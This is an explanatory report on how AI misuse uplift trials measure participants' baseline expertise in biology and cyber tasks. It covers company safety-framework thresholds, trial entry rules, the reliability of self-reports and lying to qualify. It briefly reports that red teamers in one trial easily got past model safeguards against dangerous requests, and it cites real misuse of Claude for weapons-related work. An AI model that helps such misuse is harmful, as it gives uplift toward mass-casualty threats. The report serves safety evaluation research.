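# Measuring the baseline expertise of participants in AI misuse uplift trials

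## What baseline expertise is and why an uplift trial has to measure it

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, and uplift is how much better the group with the system does. In misuse trials, the task stands in for a step towards something harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies use this kind of evidence when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

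Baseline expertise is the task-relevant knowledge and skill a participant has before the trial gives them anything. An AI system that helps a beginner complete a laboratory procedure and one that saves a professor an afternoon of work both produce uplift, but they pose different risks. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know their participants' baseline expertise.

### An example with sixty people

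Suppose sixty volunteers have a week to grow a harmless bacterium from incomplete instructions. Thirty of them, the control arm, may use the internet. The other thirty, the AI arm, may use the internet and a chatbot. Six people in the control arm succeed (20%), compared with 12 in the AI arm (40%).

The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, here 20 percentage points, so we would expect 20 extra successes when 100 such people get the AI system. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 2. ("Risk" is a term from medicine, where the outcome is usually a bad one.) The ratio can be large even when hardly anyone succeeds, since a move from 1 success in 100 to 2 in 100 is also a doubling. With only 30 people per arm, the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the researchers could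 not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

Now suppose that each arm contained 20 beginners and 10 people with a year of laboratory work behind them.

| Group | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 points | 4 |
| A year in a laboratory | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 30 points | 1.6 |
| Everyone | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 20 points | 2 |

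The chatbot is the same in every row, but the overall figure of 20 points depends on the sample, which had two beginners for every experienced person. Recruiting a different mix of people would have changed that figure. Which group gained more depends on which column one reads. Someone who sees only the bottom row and doesn't know the mix cannot tell what the chatbot would do for anyone in particular.

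Other writers use "uplift" more loosely. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, which makes it a property of the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how people abused the company's Claude models, uses the word to mean "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", judged by the speed, scale and depth of real operations. Nobody can observe the same operation without the AI, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened, whereas a trial can observe people working without AI.

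### The parts of baseline expertise

Baseline expertise consists of several things, and a person can have some of them without the others. For some tasks, a biology graduate who has never held a pipette is more expert than a technician with ten years at the bench and no degree, and for other tasks the technician is more expert.

Formal knowledge is what a person has learned from courses and reading. Wet-lab experience is hands-on practice with biological materials and equipment, and much of what it teaches is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, such as how to notice that a culture looks wrong. Chan and colleagues treat this as the main divide. They write that AI can give non-experts easier access to information, but that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill still hold them back. In one randomized study they cite, of 153 people, AI access did not significantly improve novices'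 ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another, of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review warns against comparing such estimates directly because the tasks differ so much. Still, we would expect this pattern if chatbots can supply missing facts more easily than missing bench skills. This is disputed, and Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated.

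Operational experience is practice in planning or carrying out operations, for example in the military, in intelligence or in penetration testing (breaking into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weak points). It matters when the task is to plan an attack from start to finish, because a scientifically sound plan can still fail because of problems with money, timing or secrecy, and most microbiologists have no operational experience.

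Skill in using AI is a newer component of baseline expertise. Some people know how to break a problem up for a model, give it the right context and notice its mistakes, while others ask one question and believe the answer. This skill mostly helps in the AI arm, so a trial of practised users may find more uplift than the same trial would among people who have rarely used a chatbot. General reasoning ability helps in both arms. For example, a quick reader who knows no biology may get further with a search engine than a slow reader who knows a little.

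In real cases, these parts combine unevenly. Anthropic describes a weapons engineering cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic found that such groups generally already had expertise in the hardware. The cell also knew how to manage AI. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A questionnaire that covered only programming experience would have missed most of what made these people capable.

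Tasks also require different abilities, and Chan and colleagues want future evaluations to measure five of them separately: acquiring information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A participant can start a trial strong in one and weak in another, which a single label such as "novice" doesn't show.

### Four uses of an expertise measure

Researchers first need to measure expertise to decide who can enter the trial. If they want to learn what an AI system does for people without training, they have to exclude trained biologists, so they need an entry rule and a way to check that participants meet it.

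Readers also need a measure of baseline expertise to know who was in the sample. Each team defines "novice" for itself, so it is hard to know whom a result from "novices" applies to until the team reports what its novices had studied and done.

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, but in a single small trial, one arm can still get more of the experienced people. Suppose that, among the sixty volunteers, chance puts 12 of the experienced people in the AI arm and 8 in the control arm. Even if the chatbot were useless, the researchers should expect a success rate of 23% in the AI arm and 17% in the control arm, a 6-point gap due to chance alone. Researchers who have measured skill can prevent the imbalance or correct for it in the analysis. They have to measure it before anyone uses the AI system, since a later score would reflect the AI's help as well as the participant's own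 skill.

The last use is to test whether skill moderates the effect, meaning that uplift differs by skill level. Chan and colleagues expect that it does. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the field itself may gain speed and breadth more than new competence. This argument is plausible, though it rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it leads Chan and colleagues to ask that evaluations report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

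When a trial splits its sample into two equal groups by baseline expertise, the difference between the groups' uplifts has about twice the standard error of the overall uplift. A team therefore needs about four times as many participants to estimate that difference equally precisely, and a trial large enough to detect overall uplift is often far too small to show which group AI helps more.

A measure that serves one of these purposes can fail at another. Asking "Have you ever worked in a laboratory?" may be enough to keep experienced people out, but it can't show whether uplift grows with experience, because everyone admitted gave the same answer.

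### The people named in company safety frameworks

The definition of a novice matters outside the trial because AI companies use similar definitions in their safety frameworks, the public documents that set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Several of the capability thresholds in these frameworks refer to helping a person with a stated background.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") enough meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole job without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development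 until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European law, repeats both wordings and adds a lowest tier for models that offer, at most, "minor uplift" to experts. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach, and it was still using the older one to judge its models' cyber capabilities in August.

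The current wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026. Its lower threshold concerns individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", whom a model might significantly help to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The upper threshold concerns "a well-resourced team" that could use the model to create a novel weapon when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. Many trials would class these people as experts, but in this threshold they are the ones who need help. Anthropic (2026) revised the upper threshold in May to track the threat more closely. The earlier version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas'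 *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum capability a model would need for one of them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which catch significant risks at a lower capability, and it applies these to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google describes the risk in this domain as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of such a threat, and it tests models against specific scenarios. A trial meant to help judge whether a model has reached one of these levels would have to recruit participants who match the people in the scenario. The stakes are similar to those at the other two companies. Helen King, Google DeepMind's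 vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate mitigations.

OpenAI and Anthropic use similar wordings, but slightly different people would qualify for a trial under each. A computer science graduate clearly fits Anthropic's example but fits OpenAI's definition only if the degree counts as "relevant". Neither company specifies how much bench time, operational experience or practice with AI is needed. People with no technical training fall below both descriptions, so a trial that recruited only them and found no uplift would not fully answer the companies' question.

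The frameworks are also vague about how many novices a model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the threshold could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Trials can detect only rates near the high end of that range. If 100 novices with AI access all fail, the 95% confidence interval still allows a success rate of up to about 3%. Among a million people with the same background, a rate of 0.01% would be 100 people.

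Control arms usually get the internet as it is on the day of the trial, which also doesn't match the baselines that AI companies use. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Why both ends of the scale matter

Uplift to people with a little training matters because they vastly outnumber specialists, so even a small rise in their success rate could add many capable attackers. Uplift to specialists also matters because they already have more of the skills an attack requires, and Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that scientists were already using Claude for research that could have supported weapons work.

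Much of the worry about the low end of expertise rests on expert opinion. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. They thought AI's chief threat was that it lowers the barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states.

For the high end of expertise, Anthropic published five biological cases involving research on dangerous viruses and on toxins. It described the users as "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm. The help they got varied. In one case, Anthropic's filters had restricted a researcher on avian influenza to its weakest models, and the company judged the uplift to be mostly clerical. In another, a much stronger model took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes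 smallpox. In the two toxin cases, the work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic wrote that this was by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons that could be catastrophic, and these users were experts working on novel compounds.

The cases are weak evidence about the size of any uplift, because Anthropic picked them as notable examples and nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. Another expert told her that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks to use the tools their American and European colleagues have. But the cases do show that highly trained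 people seek this help, and a trial that recruits only novices cannot measure what such people gain from it.

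## How trials have defined novices and experts

The entry rules of uplift trials differ enough that a novice in one trial may be ineligible for another. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people for the AI data and testing company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) gave one difficult problem to twelve trained biologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people for the research group Active Site. In *A Threshold Exceedance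 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected attack plans from 527 people for Amazon.

OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US research institute RAND have also run trials. Gupta and colleagues give the sample sizes for OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic but don't say how those teams checked their participants, so dashes appear in place of those details.

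| Trial | Tier | Entry rule | How the team checked it | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI, SecureBio) | Novices | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Self-report | 57 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | Novices | No wet-lab experience | Not stated | 10 |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Novices | At most two weeks of hands-on laboratory practice | Self-report | 153 |
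| Gupta and colleagues (Amazon) | Novices | At least one college-level course in the field, but no degree in it (no minimum for nuclear) | Self-report, then vetting by hand | 527 |
| Esvelt | Experts | Graduate training in biology, no knowledge of the threat tested | Not stated | 12 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Experts; students | Doctorate and professional laboratory work; one university biology course | — | 50; 50 |
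| RAND, 2024 | Several | Differed by type of team | — | 15 teams |
| Meta, 2024 | Experts; novices | Experience in attacking computer systems | Not stated | 62 |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Experts; novices | — | — | 30; 8–10 per arm |

Trials usually check expertise by asking participants about themselves. Gupta and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 registrants about their degrees and coursework, and staff then reviewed every registrant by hand. Researchers can also screen participants by performance. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how well freelance programmers repair security flaws with AI help, gave all participants two training exercises and excluded from the analysis anyone who passed neither.

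### Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people without biology training solve biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The study took place entirely on computers and covered eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. The researchers accepted participants as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds and divided them into two groups that did different work.

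The first group was ten people from outside STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, but one held a two-year degree in computer science and was working towards a bachelor's in it, another had studied computer networking, and a third was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. These backgrounds don't amount to expertise in virology, but they make "non-STEM" a loose description of the group.

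The second group was 47 people with STEM backgrounds who could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each. Zhang and colleagues list the individual backgrounds of the ten but not of the 47, so a reader can't tell how many of the 47 had taken university biology.

The two groups also had different designs. The ten alternated, working with AI on one task and without it on the next, so each person was their own comparison. A quick reader who did well would raise the scores both with and without AI. However, something a participant learned from a chatbot on one question could help on a later question without it. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 to a single condition. About 15 people did each coding task, so if they split evenly, each arm had seven or eight people, and one or two unusually good programmers could change its average a lot. Baseline expertise therefore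 mattered more in this group, although its members' backgrounds are less clear.

Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everybody received the key research paper at the start, where the control arm scored 0.58 and the AI arm 0.53. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Chan and colleagues cite comes from Zhang and colleagues, who give it a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) in the two conditions, and it is larger than the ratio of the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a risk difference of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

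#### Novices who knew AI well

Some participants in both groups had experience in testing language models or in prompt engineering (writing instructions that get good results from a model). Zhang and colleagues count "expert red teamers" (people who try to get AI systems to misbehave) among their novice profiles. These people were novices in biology, but some had much more practice with AI than the word "novice" suggests. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many participants had this experience.

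This could have raised the measured uplift. But on a molecular biology test, participants with AI scored 0.25, while models working alone scored 0.49, so the trial's novices were not, on average, especially skilled at using the tools.

The participants' background is a bigger problem for the finding about safeguards. Of the participants with AI access, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' protections against dangerous requests, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such protections barely slow misuse. But the sample included people skilled at getting past safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often an untrained person would succeed.

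#### The comparison with experts

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which they had expert scores. The novices scored 0.28 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.22 for the experts, and 0.41 on a test about handling human pathogens, compared with 0.31. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 0.33 compared with 0.25 for the novices.

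The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. On the same benchmarks, novices with AI had up to 90 minutes. The two groups therefore differed in time as well as expertise and AI access, and we don't know what the experts would have scored in 90 minutes.

The AI clearly helped the novices, because the control arm had the same 90 minutes and scored only 0.05 on the virology test. But the result doesn't show that the novices had become as skilled as experts. Four in five participants with AI asked the models outright for answers to key questions, so many of the scores reflect what a person and a chatbot could produce together.

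### Los Alamos, 2025

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with ten employees, randomly assigning five to each arm. The control arm had the internet, and the AI arm also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each participant tried to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and to prepare a sample for testing. Those who failed could try a second time.

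| Stage | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The paper's text reports that one control participant finished on the first attempt and one more on the second, but it gives the two-attempt total as three of five. The participant-by-participant results show that two finished on the second attempt, so three is correct. The test found no proinsulin for one of those two, which may be why the text counts only one. It also found none for one person in the AI arm who had finished on the first attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting proinsulin, and by that measure the arms differ by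 one person.

Even the larger gap on the first attempt is weak evidence. If the chatbot made no difference and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either arm, a random split would still put at least three of them in the same arm about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim stronger evidence than this, and they describe the study as a pilot to find out whether such measurements are possible.

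When participants said they were stuck, a specialist also offered guidance, such as help with writing another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. This was sensible for finding out where people struggle, but the control arm's 60% success rate doesn't show how often beginners would succeed unaided. The researchers concluded that the task couldn't separate the arms well because too many people could finish it without AI.

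#### What "no wet-lab experience" covers

These ten people's backgrounds are unclear. Los Alamos employs many physicists, chemists and engineers as well as administrative staff. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the participants in one place as having "no prior wet-lab experience" and in another as having no biology-lab experience. A chemist would probably fit only the second description, but an accountant or a physicist could fit either.

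People new to biology would not all start at the same level. A physicist who has never touched a bacterium may have spent years following written procedures, measuring small quantities and working out why an instrument gives a strange reading, and most of that carries over to a biology bench. The paper doesn't give the ten participants' jobs, degrees or ages, or describe any check that they lacked experience. Four of the five people in the control arm got through the first day. That could be because the work was easy, because the specialists helped, or because national laboratory staff are good at this kind of work, and the data can't separate these explanations.

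Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies record as much about each participant as research ethics rules allow. They also note that a mixed group needs a much larger sample.

The same difficulty arises in cybersecurity studies. The main participant in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) was the researcher herself, who had no hacking or penetration testing experience. She solved four of five competition puzzles with an AI tool built for security work. But she had a background as a systems engineer, and people who know how computer systems fit together already know much of what a hacker needs.

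### Esvelt's biologists, 2025

In late 2024, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, was one of a group of scientists about to publish a 299-page report on mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and the report warned that they could be catastrophic if anyone made them. Because almost nobody had seen the reasoning before publication, and it was not in the models' training data, Esvelt could test whether an AI system would help capable biologists reach the same conclusion on their own.

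Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in the biological sciences, all broadly unaware of the danger, and gave them an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two could use only web search. Copies of the same Claude model graded the answers out of 100, following a rubric taken from the report. The ten with Claude averaged 28.5 and the two without it averaged 43.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, Esvelt had a 2010 magazine article on a related idea graded in the same way, and it scored 36, above the average for the group with Claude.

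Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to reveal any answers. After 15 minutes, the model's summary scored 80.2. The biologists had mostly accepted its first assertions, one of which was wrong and misled many of them. Esvelt instead asked for examples and told it to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored only 5 even when he questioned it.

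This was a very small study of one threat, and the 80.2 comes from a single user, Esvelt. He also co-wrote the report on which the grading rubric was based, so he knew which topics were worth pursuing. He acknowledges this and says he can't rule out having passed hints to the models.

Still, the result is awkward for any trial with a single expert tier. All twelve participants were experts by training, but they lacked knowledge of one particular problem. More training in general biology might not have supplied it, since the report's own authors were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could thrive. Esvelt therefore distinguishes "threat-aware" experts, who already know about the danger in question, from "naive" experts, who have the training without that knowledge. He suggests that models may become able to help threat-aware experts first, then naive experts and finally unskilled people.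 In his test, Sonnet could help only threat-aware experts.

### Degrees, courses, weeks of practice and jobs

Each of the usual markers of expertise catches something real. They disagree about individuals, though, and each has blind spots.

A degree is easy to define and verify, but it is weak evidence of how much hands-on experience a person has or how recent it is. It can also miss a lot about a person's specialty, as Esvelt's study shows. A degree also creates an arbitrary cutoff. Gupta and colleagues admit people partway through a biology degree as novices and exclude those who have finished one, so a student could become ineligible by graduating without having learned anything new.

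Coursework in specific subjects is a better measure of relevant knowledge than "a science degree". For biological attack planning, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or cell biology. Anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not count. This requirement fits OpenAI's definition of a novice, but the resulting tier is wide. Advanced Placement classes, which American pupils take in high school, counted towards the minimum, so someone who had passed one such class could be in the same tier as a third-year biology student. Coursework also leaves out what people teach themselves. The tier's upper limit partly allows for this by counting equivalent professional or recreational experience, but someone has to judge what is equivalent.

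Gupta and colleagues argue for both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. They say people with no technical education couldn't turn a model's instructions into action, so they add little risk. They also say people above the maximum could already plan an attack, and including them would inflate the measured effect. The first argument may be right, but it rests on an assumption that a trial could test, and the Scale AI trial found that people from outside STEM gained from chatbots on written tasks. The second is doubtful when assignment is random, because skilled people then raise the scores of both arms, and the measured gain could shrink if they score near the top without help. A stronger reason the researchers give is that most company frameworks focus on people who could not otherwise pose a threat, so those are the people to recruit.

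Counting weeks of practice, as Active Site did, comes closest to measuring what matters in laboratory work. The count excludes knowledge from books, so a final-year biology student and a history student can have the same total. It also treats all weeks as equal, although two weeks of growing cells teach more than two weeks of labelling tubes. Participants also have to decide for themselves whether to include school practicals.

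Occupation can reflect what someone has learned through years of work, including skills that no course covers. It is also the usual marker of operational experience, which few degrees cover. Gupta and colleagues accepted experts to grade the attack plans if they had a doctorate in the tactics of violent groups, substantial published research on them, or long service (typically ten years or more) in military, intelligence or police roles dealing with terrorism or organised crime. But a job title indicates only roughly what someone does, and an employer's name is even less precise, as the Los Alamos pilot shows.

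The trials would classify the same person differently. A third-year biology student with one week of bench work would count as a novice for Amazon's biological task and for Active Site, but Los Alamos would exclude her because of that week. OpenAI would have placed her in its student group, and she would not have qualified for Scale AI's non-STEM group. A philosophy graduate who has never studied science could be accepted by Scale AI, Los Alamos and Active Site. Amazon would accept him only for the nuclear task, where Gupta and colleagues dropped the minimum science background because the scenario was about smuggling material, which ordinary courses don't teach.

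When one trial finds a large uplift for "novices" and another finds little, the difference may be due as much to the participants as to the task or the model.

### What the STREAM standard asks teams to disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version is for benchmarks, which usually involve people only to provide a score to compare with the model's.

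When a report includes such a comparison, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to give at least the number of participants and their qualifications. If it calls them experts, it must also name their specific fields and give their education or professional experience. For full credit, it must describe how the team recruited them and disclose anything likely to skew the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. McCaslin and colleagues ask for these details because "expert" can be interpreted in many ways and may include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat.

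They also call for reporting how much time participants had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires reporting how the team motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. Zhang and colleagues state the time limits for both experts and novices, and without those limits a reader could not see how unequal the comparison was.

In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues give provisional guidance on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. They recommend that a team that says it recruited novices explain how it applied the term, how it found participants, and what their age, education and earlier experience of chemistry and biology were. The team should also report participants' experience with AI and what AI training it gave them. Several interviewees said cognitive tests or questionnaires can also be useful.

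The appendix warns about using an organisation's own employees. Staff at AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know a lot about the subject. Colleagues may also help each other in a trial meant to measure what each can do alone. Los Alamos recruited only its own staff but kept participants apart while they worked. At Scale AI, most participants in the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour.

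All three trials fall short of this advice. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants had worked with language models before, but not how many or in which arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't report their participants' education or experience with AI. Esvelt doesn't name his biologists' fields, which would have helped readers judge how close each one's expertise was to the problem. Two of these studies were very small and presented as exploratory, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a company's safety report, but the missing details would have fit in a short table.

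McCaslin and colleagues ask uplift teams to describe their participants, but not to say how they confirmed those descriptions. A team could follow all of this guidance and publish a full account of what its novices said about themselves without knowing whether it was true.

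## How well self-reports and screening tests capture real skill

Participants can misreport their expertise because they misjudge it or because they lie to get into a paid study. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly in psychology, medicine and software engineering. Evidence from biology laboratories is scarce, so uplift researchers have to extrapolate from these fields.

### How well people judge their own ability

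Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, pooled 22 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones). Each compared people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's assessment. The average correlation was .29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. All but one of the 22 correlations fell between .09 and .39. The exception was language ability, at .63, probably because people quickly notice when they speak a foreign language badly. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found an average of .32.

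Suppose a team uses only self-ratings to split its volunteers into a less skilled half and a more skilled half. With a correlation of .29 between self-ratings and skill, and assuming both follow a bell curve, about 59% of volunteers would land in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance.

Narrow questions tend to produce more accurate self-ratings. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was .28 when people rated a specific ability and .18 when they rated a broad one, so "Can you move a bacterial culture to a fresh plate without contaminating it?" should work better than "How good are you at biology?" People also judged themselves more accurately on familiar tasks (.32) than on unfamiliar ones (.26), and on simple tasks (.32) than on very complex ones (.20), although each of those comparisons rests on only two meta-analyses. Novices in an uplift trial are rating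 themselves on tasks that are both unfamiliar and complex.

None of the 22 meta-analyses focuses on laboratory technique or computer security. The closest one covers medical skills, where the correlation was .22 across 30 studies and 4,057 people.

A correlation also can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, as Zell and Krizan point out. If every volunteer overrated themselves by two points out of ten, the correlation would not change. But a team that admitted only volunteers who rated themselves three or lower would turn away many of the people it wanted.

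Most entry rules rely on facts, such as courses taken or weeks at the bench, which people can report more accurately than they can rate themselves. But these facts may be weak evidence of skill. In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues asked 128 German computing students about their background, then gave them 40 minutes to work through ten programming tasks.

| What the students reported | Correlation with tasks solved | Students who answered |
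|---|---|---|
| Own programming experience, from 1 to 10 | .54 | 70 |
| Experience compared with classmates | .40 | 127 |
| Years of programming | .36 | 123 |
| Courses that involved writing code | .14 | 123 |
| Years of programming on larger projects, such as in a company | .00 | 127 |
| Years at university | −.06 | 126 |

The students' own overall judgment did best, at .54, but a technical error lost 58 of the answers to that question, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly .35 to .69. Courses and years at university, the kind of thing entry rules count, were nearly useless.

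Education and years of practice predicted little partly because all 128 participants were second-year students who had taken similar courses, so neither measure varied much. Feigenspan and colleagues expect both to matter more among experienced programmers. But a novice tier is also a narrow group. Once an entry rule has removed everyone with more than two weeks of practice, the remaining differences in practice time are small and probably poor predictors of who will do well.

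Software researchers have often failed to report whether or how they measured participants' programming experience. Feigenspan and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 that reported experiments on how people understand programs. The experimenters didn't mention programming experience in 45 papers, didn't explain how they had measured it in 39, and used a test in only three.

### When understating experience pays

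Applicants get into a novice trial by saying they lack experience, whereas most paid studies with an entry rule admit people who claim something, such as a job or an illness. A biology student who spent last summer in a laboratory can qualify for Active Site's trial by not mentioning that work. If she then does well, the team has no obvious reason to suspect her, since some real beginners do well too.

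A programming test will catch someone who falsely claims to be a programmer, but no test can prove that a person lacks a skill, because people with an incentive to hide their experience can deliberately answer wrongly.

Researchers have measured how often people deny something about themselves to qualify for a paid study. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (2019), Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues offered 2,275 American adults $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute online survey on vaccines. Some participants qualified only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. In a control group with no reason to lie, 52.2% reported a recent flu vaccine. In the groups that had to deny having one to get paid, 41.8% to 46.7% reported one.

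Fernandez Lynch and colleagues estimate that 10.5% to 19.9% of people who had been vaccinated lied about it to get into the study. Where people had to claim a vaccine they hadn't had, the estimates were 20.7% to 22.8%. Offering more money didn't produce more lying. The estimates for single groups are rough because each group had only about 325 people. At $5, for example, the gap between the control group and the group that had to deny being vaccinated was under 6 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

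An uplift trial may tempt people more to lie, since it can pay far more than $20 for days or weeks of work, and nobody knows whether the rate of lying would stay flat at those sums. It may also deter lying, because staff usually meet the participants, and a liar would have to keep up the deception in person. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients conceal their medical history to stay eligible. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* treats the benefit of smaller payments as uncertain, partly because of the result from Fernandez Lynch and colleagues.

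False claims distort a sample most when the people a team wants to recruit are rare. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found in four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, that a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify. If 20 of 1,000 people own an unusual product and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to, the study gets 20 real owners and 49 impostors. People who have never worked in a laboratory are common, so false claims should distort a novice trial less if it recruits from the general public. They should be a bigger problem for a team that advertises in a university biology department, because many of its applicants have laboratory experience that they could hide.

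Not paying participants would remove the motive to lie, but hardly anyone would do several days of laboratory work for free. *Digital Deception*, a paper on fraud in online surveys, describes a recruitment test in which a $15 payment brought in 142 genuine responses in 17 hours. Without payment, the researchers got 24 in 60 hours and spent about four times as much on advertising.

A more practical defence is to hide the entry rule. Respondents to the vaccine survey saw the rule before they answered. Chandler and Paolacci found that some participants worked out a rule after a study had turned them away, or guessed it from similar studies. To make the rule harder to work out, a team can ask neutral questions about many kinds of experience, not reveal which ones matter, and refuse second applications. Checks by hand, like those Gupta and colleagues did for Amazon, can also find laboratory work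 that an applicant left out but that appears in degree transcripts, CVs or public profiles.

Test scores can sometimes reveal that a participant is pretending to know less than they do. On twelve questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get three right on average, and will get none right only about 3% of the time. A score of zero therefore suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. This check misses participants who hide their knowledge by answering at random.

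### Building a screening test

A screening test for a novice trial mainly catches people who misjudged their skill or didn't think their experience counted, since people hiding their skill can fail on purpose. A test for an expert tier can also catch people who exaggerate their skill, because nobody can pass it by pretending.

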